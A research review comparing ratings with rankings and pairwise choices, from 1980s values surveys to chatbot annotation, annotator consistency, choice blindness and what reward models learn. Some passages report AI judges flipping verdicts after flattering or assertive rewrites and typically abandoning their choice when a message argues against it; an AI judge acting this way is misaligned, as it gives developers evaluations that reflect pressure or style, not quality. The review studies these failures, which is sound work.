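Values researchers have argued for decades over whether people should rank values or rate them. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared the two formats in the 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. A report version, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, describes the experiment in detail. The survey randomly assigned people to rank or rate 13 qualities a child might have, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Those who ranked picked the three most desirable qualities and the three least important, then the single most desirable and the single least important. Those who rated scored each quality from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 973 parents.

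On average, the rankings and ratings put the qualities in almost the same order, with honesty first in both and a correlation of 0.966. But in the rankings, parents who valued self-direction (good judgment, curiosity) more tended to value conformity (obedience, good manners) less, while in the ratings, parents who valued one tended to value the other as well, with a correlation of 0.68. Neither result settles whether the two values conflict. Ranking one quality higher means ranking another lower, which pushes the correlation down, and a habit of giving high scores pushes the correlation between ratings up.

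The researchers therefore checked which format better showed the expected links with parents' backgrounds. Education, occupation, income, race and religion together explained 44% of the variation in how much parents favored self-direction over conformity when they ranked, and 27% when they rated. This favors ranking, although the two figures come from different people and different statistical models.

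Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, traced the discrepancy between ratings and rankings to people who rate every quality as equally and highly desirable. Without these people, the ratings gave results similar to those usually found with rankings. Krosnick and Alwin concluded that these people were avoiding difficult choices, and that ranking may be the better method because it prevents this.

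But some people may value the qualities about equally, and a ranking forces them to invent an order. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, had the same people rank and rate 42 values. The participants also gave their attitudes on 30 controversial issues and judged how ethically acceptable 74 kinds of behavior were. The researchers tested 36 links they expected to find, half between a value and a related attitude, and half between valuing honesty and judgments of dishonest acts.

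Ratings did better overall. The researchers divided participants into three groups by how many values they had rated differently. Ratings tended to do better in the groups that made few or a moderate number of distinctions, but the researchers reported no such advantage in the group that made many. So the people Krosnick and Alwin removed from their analysis seem to be among those whose values ranking measures worst.

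The two teams also tested different things. Parents' backgrounds may mainly affect which values they put first, while someone's view of a dishonest act may depend on how much they care about honesty in absolute terms, which a ranking doesn't measure. Ratings could have had an unfair advantage if participants also gave their attitudes and moral judgments on numerical scales, because a habit of using extreme numbers would affect both sets of answers. Neither study observed what people did. Maio and colleagues asked what behavior people found acceptable, so their result doesn't establish which format better predicts whether someone will lie.

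A later experiment suggests that ranking and rating often give similar results for the same person. In *Two of a kind*, Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016) twice asked roughly 5,500 people in the Netherlands, at least two months apart, which of 17 aspects of a job mattered to them. Some people ranked both times, some rated both times, and the rest switched formats. After adjusting the ratings for each person's general tendency to call things important, the researchers found the same two groups with both formats. One cared most about the work itself, and the other cared more about conditions such as pay. A large share of people showed similar priorities in both formats.

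Each format still had its own bias. One group of respondents barely distinguished between aspects in their ratings, which the ranking task ruled out by design. The position of an aspect in the list affected the rankings but not the ratings.

### Ratings and choices of chatbot answers

Early evidence on AI answers seemed to show much less agreement. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had crowdworkers judge 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model. Thirteen people rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw them in pairs and picked the better one or "equal". The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format and counted the answer with the higher combined rating as the winner.

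The formats disagreed in 59% of comparisons. (The paper's text gives 58%, apparently swapping the figure for people with the one for an AI judge.) But most of these mismatches involved a tie:

| Ratings and choices | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same verdict, including ties in both | 40.6% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |
| Tie in the ratings, winner in the choices | 27.5% |
| Winner in the ratings, tie in the choices | 17.5% |

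Only one comparison in seven was an outright reversal. Where both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer 66% of the time.

Much of the remaining disagreement may have little to do with format. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the combined choices of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". By the same scoring, the ratings and choices agreed 63% of the time (40.6 plus half of 45). So the two formats disagreed about as much as different people did within one format. The comparison is rough, because the ratings and choices each combined three people's judgments, which should have made them steadier and raised their agreement above that level. The mismatches also tended to occur when the answers were close in quality.

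It is also unclear which attributes each format favors here. In one example, people choosing between two answers liked the denser one, while people rating it marked it down for its density. The opposite happened in a case mentioned in the paper's summary. With bets, by contrast, Lichtenstein and Slovic could predict which bet would get the higher price.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both collected from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts. People judged the picks against answers from another OpenAI model, using both ratings and choices. The table shows how far each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate.

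| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By rating | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The model trained on choices looked much better than the one trained on ratings when people chose between answers, but this advantage disappeared when people rated them. The model trained on ratings then scored 0.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer who both trains and tests with choices could therefore overestimate the improvement.

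Ratings and choices agree much better when the same people give both. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators first scored two answers on five-point scales, then said which was better and by how much. They could not call a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid. The difference between the helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference.

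That figure probably overstates how well scores and comparisons would match if researchers collected them separately. The annotators compared the answers right after scoring them, so they could easily keep their judgments consistent. The researchers also used only the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely.

Still, the comparison added information. In 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them. Two answers can both deserve a 3 even though one is slightly better, because a five-point scale is too coarse to record the difference.

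Wang and colleagues used the data to train reward models and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Choices, ignoring preference strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

Choices did about as well as ratings once the training took preference strength into account, and combining the two did slightly better than either alone. But each RewardBench question only asks which of two answers is better, so it doesn't test whether a model can detect that both are bad. The formats differ more in that respect. The model trained on ratings gives scores that mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 0 means unhelpful and 4 means perfectly helpful. The researchers' best model, whose training ended with choices, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only when compared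 with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

### When a comparison magnifies style

A judge who has to choose between two answers may base the choice on an irrelevant difference. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four AI models as judges. The judges first evaluated pairs of answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. The rewriting changed the verdict in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers directly, and in 9% when they scored each answer separately.

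Scores might look more stable only because they are too coarse to register small changes. To test this, the researchers used prompts with formatting rules that a computer could check. When both answers followed every rule, the right verdict was a tie. Separate scores tied 85 to 93% of the time, but direct comparisons did so only 2 to 7% of the time, even though the judges could declare a tie. The researchers then made one answer break at least one rule and gave that answer an assertive style. Direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two rules, while separate scores stayed about as accurate as before. So the scores could register differences, at least when a rule was broken, but this test doesn't show whether they would register subtler faults.

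These results concern AI judges, but style can also affect people's ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5. Those ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive other crowdworkers found the answers. This may partly be because good answers tend to sound confident. But a separate group who looked for specific errors missed more factual mistakes in assertive answers, judging by the researchers' own careful checks. Factual errors also lowered the ratings much less than a refusal to answer did. The raters saw two answers at a time, which may have encouraged them to compare. Nobody seems to have repeated the rewriting experiment with people using both formats, so the gap between 35% and 9% may not hold for human annotators.

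### Combining order and level

Choices are useful mainly because they remove differences in how people use a scale. Suppose a strict annotator would give a good reply 4 and a poor reply 2, while a generous one would give them 7 and 5. Both would choose the good reply. But if the strict annotator rates only the good reply and the generous one rates only the poor reply, the poor reply scores higher, 5 to 4. Ratings, however, can record that every option is bad, which is their main advantage.

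Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured both advantages with 15 experts on Chinese painting. Each group of five experts judged 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 and compared paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. The experts agreed more on the order of the paintings when comparing them than when rating them. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means identical orders, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

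Each expert made 612 comparisons for every 50 ratings, so errors in the comparisons had more chance to cancel out. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgments. Better agreement doesn't prove that the order is right, since experts can share a prejudice.

The comparisons ranked the paintings within each type, but they couldn't show how good the best landscape was or whether it was better than the best flower painting. To work that out, the researchers used paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on as anchors. If experts agree that one painting deserves a 2 and another a 4, a painting that falls between them in the comparisons should score between 2 and 4.

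Two methods of turning the comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.28 points without the anchors and 0.16 points with them. Some of this closer agreement is automatic, because both methods used the same anchors. If all five experts rate famous painters too highly, the anchored scores for those painters will also be too high.

This design requires many judgments. It took 45,900 comparisons alongside 3,750 ratings, about 12 comparisons per rating, and still covered only half of the possible pairs. Going from 50 paintings to 100 would raise the number of possible pairs from 1,225 to 4,950. Ranking is also slower than rating. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites an estimate that it takes three times as long for a list of values.

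Wang and colleagues asked annotators to rate two answers and then compare them, which takes three judgments per pair instead of one. The first task can also influence the second. Moors and colleagues describe a 1975 study in which people gave consistently lower ratings after a ranking task, and a 2011 study in which ranking items first led people to distinguish more between them in their ratings. The greater distinction could be useful, but it means that agreement between ratings and rankings is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

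A hybrid that takes less work keeps the choice and adds an answer such as "neither response is valid". Even if annotators agree on what counts as valid, this answer helps only if developers use it. Wang and colleagues excluded the pairs that annotators had rejected this way from their training data, so their reward models learned nothing from them.

With four answers, a developer could instead ask annotators to pick the best one and then rate only that one. If it gets 2 out of 7, the other three are presumably no better, so one extra judgment sets an upper limit for all four. That limit would still depend on how strict the annotator is, and people might rate an answer more generously once they have chosen it. The developer could measure that effect by having some annotators rate the same answers without seeing the alternatives.

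## Studies that measure the same choice twice

Researchers who collect a rating alongside each choice still can't tell whether the person would give the same answers next week. The woman who picked the faith-based reply might pick it every time, or she might have had no view and clicked on something because the form required it.

The political scientist Philip Converse raised the second possibility in 1964, after analyzing interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. Real changes of mind would add up over time, so answers four years apart should match less well than answers two years apart. But on one question about the role of government, the match was about equally poor over both intervals. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion on it and answered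 more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that vague questions could make people with real opinions look just as erratic.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a middle case in 1995. People often have no ready-made preference, so they construct one from whichever relevant considerations the question brings to mind. The people who chose one bet but priced the other higher are a standard example of these constructed preferences.

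| What lies behind the answer | Same question again | Same question in new words or a new order |
|---|---|---|
| A settled attitude | Same answer | Same answer |
| A constructed preference | Usually the same answer | The answer may change |
| A non-attitude, with two options | Same answer half the time | Same answer half the time |

Asking people to choose twice is rarely enough to tell a weak preference from no preference. In the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same chatbot answer as before 68% of the time. That would happen if everyone picked their favorite 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), or if people had fixed preferences in 36% of the comparisons and flipped a coin in the other 64% (0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68). A third round wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same choice all three times in 52% of comparisons. Ten rounds would help, because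 weak preferences would produce ten identical choices in 11% of comparisons, while the mixture of fixed preferences and coin flips would do so in 36%.

The participants could also say how strong their preferences were. When they had called an answer "much better", they preferred it again 74% of the time (46 comparisons), compared with 59% for "slightly better" (29 comparisons). With so few comparisons, that difference could be chance. The second session also allowed "about the same", so some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to a tie.

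### Choosing the same patient again

The most thorough retests of forced choices concern kidney transplants. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and every session included the same six pairs of patients among dozens of others. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognize.

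When nearly everyone agreed on which patient to choose, individuals almost always made their usual choice, at least 99% of the time in the larger of the two studies. On controversial pairs, they did so about 86 to 88% of the time. Someone who chose by flipping a coin 20 times would score about 59% on this measure, because one side usually comes up a little more often. So most people weren't guessing, even on the controversial pairs.

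On one controversial pair, the group split 53 to 47, although individuals made their usual choice 86% of the time. Much of the split therefore came from lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues showed that repeated questions can reveal such disagreement.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version. More than 1,400 people took part, and the analysis kept the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, they departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced. Because of this selection, the figures may understate how inconsistent answers are in ordinary surveys.

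Some of the changes weren't random. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and each person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Many people came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or become tired and taken shortcuts. A developer would want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but Keswani and colleagues point out that the developer can't distinguish them from the choices alone.

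Interviews provide an example of the first kind. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), when the interviewer asked two people for their reasons, they changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. Their answers changed because they had thought about the question.

People also answer fairly consistently when the question isn't about values. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, then rate some pairs again in reverse order after a long delay. Of 24 repeated ratings of overall similarity, 16 matched the first rating and the other 8 differed by one point.

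### Rating the same answer again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine them. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a language model with a reward model.) The researchers looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, both of ratings rather than choices. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers out of 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

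The researchers used a language model to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Both figures include a lot of reasonable behavior. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers, so in the others people may have liked one answer more. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them. Their detailed results imply that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" were people rating the more harmful prompt at least 15 points higher.

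The three PluriHarms pairs that made the same request in different words are a better test. The two ratings in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. Two prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one annotator rated the first 100 and the second 0. Wording mattered much less for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, where 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

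In PRISM, the researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences, including the Kanye West answer, which might seem balanced or evasive depending on what the reader has in mind.

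The classification depends on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They counted all the greetings and thanks as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. But PRISM shows people several answers at once, so a greeting might score 10 beside a warmer one and 100 beside a worse one. The researchers also selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases don't show how common non-attitudes are.

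#### Removing the inconsistent annotators

According to the paper's summary, removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by about 13 points out of 100.

The effects in the appendix are smaller. The 13-point gap is between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, with the more consistent half rating prompts as more harmful. So removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts.

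Nobody in PluriHarms rated a prompt twice, so its measure of inconsistency is also not a retest. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A low ratio means the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly.

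That would penalize people with careful views. Suppose one annotator rates every prompt about pupils' records at 70. Another rates a question about how a school records grades at 5 and a request for pupils' personal details at 80. The second annotator looks less consistent but is paying more attention to what each prompt asks. This is likely to happen in PluriHarms, because its prompts were written to range from benign to clearly harmful.

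So the reversed verdicts show that the two halves apply different standards, but not that the less consistent half has no real opinions. A developer who dropped the less consistent half would get a stricter chatbot, partly because people who judge prompts case by case would have less influence. We also can't tell from ratings how often a forced choice would change, since someone whose scores change by 20 points from week to week might still pick the same answer every time.

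### Defending the option they rejected

Other experiments test what people do when an experimenter secretly swaps the option they chose for another. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected face instead. People reported the switch in only 13% of those trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In the rest, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, which researchers call choice blindness.

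The effect extends beyond faces to moral and political opinions. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a paper survey that secretly reversed two of the moral opinions people had just given. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original position. In an Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, people noticed 40% of 131 altered answers. Those who noticed assumed they had made a mistake themselves, and nobody suspected a trick.

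In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the method on annotation of chatbot answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers and explained about half of their choices. For four of the pairs, the page asking for an explanation showed the answer the worker had rejected and labeled it as their choice. Workers noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One worker had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

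Wu also tested 15 AI judges, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are now well behind the best models. After each judge had chosen an answer and given its reasons, Wu sent a message calmly stating that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. This test was easier than the one people faced, because the models could reread their earlier choice in the conversation. When the models had first given only their choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but six models still almost always caught the error.

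The judges were much easier to sway openly. When a message described their choice correctly but argued that the other answer was much better, the typical model switched 91% of the time. This is a failure to stand by a judgment rather than to notice a swap, and it is a good reason to hide the developer's opinion from an AI judge.

### Does "not noticed" mean "no preference"?

People can have a preference and still not notice a swap. They may trust the page's record of what they picked and explain the text in front of them. The Argentine participants who blamed themselves for the altered answers show how strong that trust can be.

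The explanations in Wu's experiment are the best evidence against the inference. In 34.5% of the swaps, workers didn't report anything wrong but described features of the answer they had originally chosen. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer. Another 35.5% were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it." AI raters did most of this sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain, but at least some of the workers who didn't report a problem still had their original choice in mind.

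Detection rates also depend on how researchers measure them. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents spoke up about a swap at once, but 55 to 58% said afterwards that they had noticed something. The second figure may be too high, because people who are asked about a swap can guess that one took place. Grassi and colleagues avoid that problem by measuring pupils and behavior, and report signs that some people register swaps they don't mention.

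How often people notice a swap also depends on what they are choosing between. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* found that people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones. This difference seems unlikely to mean that people have half as many preferences about sad faces.

A better test would have people make each choice several times before any swap. If people mostly missed swaps on pairs where their earlier choices had been close to random, choice blindness would be a sign of missing preferences. The repeats have to come first because a swap can change what people like. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people's liking for the option they had rejected can rise within seconds of a swap.

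Choice blindness casts doubt on the reasons people give for their choices. If someone can explain a choice they never made, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of why they made a real one. This doubt applies to the written reasons in Community Alignment, though the choices recorded there are still the ones people made.

### Flipping labels on purpose

To test how unreliable choices affect training, Wu took Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 pairs of answers and swapped the winner and loser in a random share of them. These swaps were separate from the ones that went unnoticed in the study of the 50 workers, which didn't alter any training data. Wu then trained two small reward models on the altered data, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

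The margin, the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, fell by half in the smaller model when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and in the larger model when 32.6% were wrong. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, barely changed at first, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the wrong labels. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to the level of guessing only when half the labels were wrong.

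This pattern follows largely from the Bradley-Terry model. If an answer would normally win a share p of its comparisons, and a share s of the labels are flipped at random, it will appear to win

p′ = s + (1 − 2s)p

With 16.3% of labels flipped, an answer that should win 95% of the time appears to win 80% of the time, and the best-fitting score difference drops from 2.94 to 1.41. As long as fewer than 50% of labels are flipped, the better answer still wins more than half its comparisons, so the model still ranks it higher, but with less confidence.

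If every score difference shrank by the same proportion, picking the highest-scoring answer would give the same result as before, so a smaller margin doesn't necessarily mean that half the information is lost. In practice, flipped labels also change the order of some answers. When Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the quality of the picks declined as more labels were flipped, although each model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers available. Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the results show agreement with that model rather than with people.

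Real annotators are harder to place on this scale. A non-attitude produces a random answer, which matches any given label half the time, so flipping 16.3% of labels is equivalent to making about a third of annotators' answers random. In the kidney studies, people went against their usual choice on controversial pairs about 10 to 18% of the time. But the original Anthropic labels presumably already contain similar inconsistency, and Wu's flips added to it.

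Flipping labels at random may also understate the effect of wavering, because people waver most on close pairs. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly eliminated the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. But this test exaggerates wavering, because it reversed every label on the close pairs, and people who can't decide between two options pick each about half the time.

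### What a 75% preference is worth

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. Random utility models such as Bradley-Terry were built for such cases. Under Bradley-Terry, 75% corresponds to a score difference of 1.1. This annotator would give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), so a poor retest result is compatible with a real preference.

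The researchers accept this for constructed preferences, but object that a random utility model can't distinguish these preferences from non-attitudes or from habits the model shouldn't learn. The objection about non-attitudes seems weaker for choices between two options. Someone with no preference who picks at random will choose each option about half the time, so their answers add noise without favoring either one. These answers make real differences look smaller, as ties do when people have to choose.

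Habits are a more serious problem because they can look like preferences. Suppose an annotator picks A every time it appears first and half the time when it appears second. With the order randomized, A wins 75% of the time. If A always came first, it would win every time and seem much better than B. Showing the pair in both orders distinguishes this annotator from one who picks A 75% of the time in either position.

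Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Rewording some of the items would also reveal preferences that depend on phrasing. A preference can also depend on circumstances for good reasons. The bereaved woman might want the faith-based reply at home and a secular one at work. Her preference would look weak if averaged over both places, even though she knows what she wants in each.

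## What reward models trained on choices recover

The data used to train a reward model doesn't show whether the bereaved woman was at home or at work when she picked a reply. Most developers also train on anonymous picks. The model still gives each reply a single score, which depends partly on things unrelated to anyone's values, such as which replies the developer chose to compare.

### The closest scores to the data

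Most analyses of reward models assume that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the comparisons instead. With unlimited data, the comparisons give the probability that one answer beats the other in each pair. Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all these probabilities only if, for any three answers A, B and C, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C.

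A group can easily break this rule. Suppose 55% of bereaved people rank the faith-based reply (A) first, the secular reply (B) second and the support group (C) last, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats B with 55% of the votes, and B beats C every time. The rule would then require A to beat C every time too, but A gets only 55% of the votes against C.

When no scores fit, training finds the closest ones. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the usual training loss equals a constant plus the average, over all the comparisons, of

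p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where q is the reward model's prediction for the pair. This penalty is zero when q equals p and grows as the two move apart. Because the average runs over comparisons, a pair that annotators judge ten times as often counts ten times as much. The table shows the effect on the three replies.

| Pair | Actual votes | Fitted, all pairs equally common | Fitted, A against B ten times as common |
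|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% | 53% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | 77% |

In the first fit, B scores 0.53 points higher than A, although most people prefer A. In the second, A scores higher. The order switches once annotators compare A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compare either one with C. People's opinions are the same in both cases, and collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't change either result.

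A perfect fit isn't strong evidence about people either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly whenever the winners and losers for a prompt come from two independent sources. If a developer took every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one, the Bradley-Terry model would fit perfectly even though nobody had judged any answers. An answer's score would be the logarithm of how many times more often the strong model writes it than the weak one does.

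The amount of data needed to fit the scores depends on the size of the gaps between the answers' scores and on whether chains of comparisons connect all the answers. Annotators don't normally compare answers to different prompts, so scores for different prompts have no common zero point.

### The average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that if a developer samples all pairs equally often and puts no limits on the scores, the scores rank the answers by their average win rate against the other answers. This average is called the Borda count, after a voting rule in which candidates earn points for each place in a voter's ranking.

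The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. For the three replies, the average win rates are:

- A: (55% + 55%)/2 = 55%
- B: (45% + 100%)/2 = 72.5%
- C: (45% + 0%)/2 = 22.5%

The reward model therefore ranks B first. If the developer drops C, A wins 55 to 45, so including a reply that nobody ranks first changes which of the other two wins. Training on pairs avoids the vote splitting that can occur with menus of four, but the winner can still depend on which other replies are included.

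There is a good case for either winner. A majority prefers A to each alternative, and it seems odd that the support group should affect a choice between the other two. But nobody ranks B last, while 45% rank A last.

We can't use average utility to choose between A and B without knowing how strong people's preferences are. Suppose the first group values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the second values them at 0, 10 and 5. B then has the higher average, at 9.45 to A's 5.5. But if the first group's values are 10, 1 and 0 and the second group's are 8, 10 and 9, A has the higher average, at 9.1 to B's 5.05. Both cases produce the same rankings. The Borda count in effect assumes that each step down a person's ranking lowers utility by the same amount.

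It also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 55% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 45% and A would come first.

Hidden context can hurt a minority badly. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot for college applicants asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

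The researchers propose training a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, where a wide range suggests hidden context. In Anthropic's dataset, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict between the two goals. Penalizing answers with a wide range of scores also made the model much less likely to favor answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

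#### How the sampled answers change the winner

In practice, developers don't sample all possible answers equally often, and small differences in sampling can change which answer ranks highest. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), half the population values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the best average, 5, but raising the third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% is enough to make the first answer rank highest. The researchers stress that this would happen even with infinite data.

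They also argue that the average win rate promotes mediocrity. In their example, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries (valuing long at 4, medium at 1 and short at 0), a third have the reverse preferences, and a third slightly prefer medium summaries (valuing them at 1 and the others at 0). Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones 1, but medium summaries have the highest average win rate. They win only 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative, though, so a real dataset could easily show a different order by chance.

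Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They inferred each political group's utilities from its answers. The third of the four answers had the highest average win rate, although no group preferred it most, and changing the mix of comparisons put a different answer first. This is a reanalysis of a question they selected, and the utilities depend on an assumed formula, so the result doesn't show how often reward models make the same mistake.

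The comparison with voting has limits too. An election has a fixed list of candidates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, notes that a language model can write an enormous variety of answers and changes while developers collect data. An answer's average win rate can therefore change during training even if nobody changes their mind.

### How much average utility training can lose

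Suppose a developer simply wants the highest average utility. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example in which choices are a poor guide to it. Seventy percent of people prefer A to B by 1 point, and 30% prefer B to A by M points. If everyone chooses as the Bradley-Terry model describes, A's share of the picks is

0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−M)

where σ is the logistic function. When M is 3, A gets 52.6% of the picks, although B is better by 0.2 points on average. When M is 100, A still gets 51.2%, and B is better by 29.3 points. Once the minority picks B nearly every time, caring more about it hardly changes the vote.

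Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad this can get. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the utility they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how closely choices follow them:

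P(A over B) = σ(β · (u(A) − u(B)))

The table gives the distortion for large β and unlimited data.

| Method | Any answer allowed | Model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward-model training | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Grows at least exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

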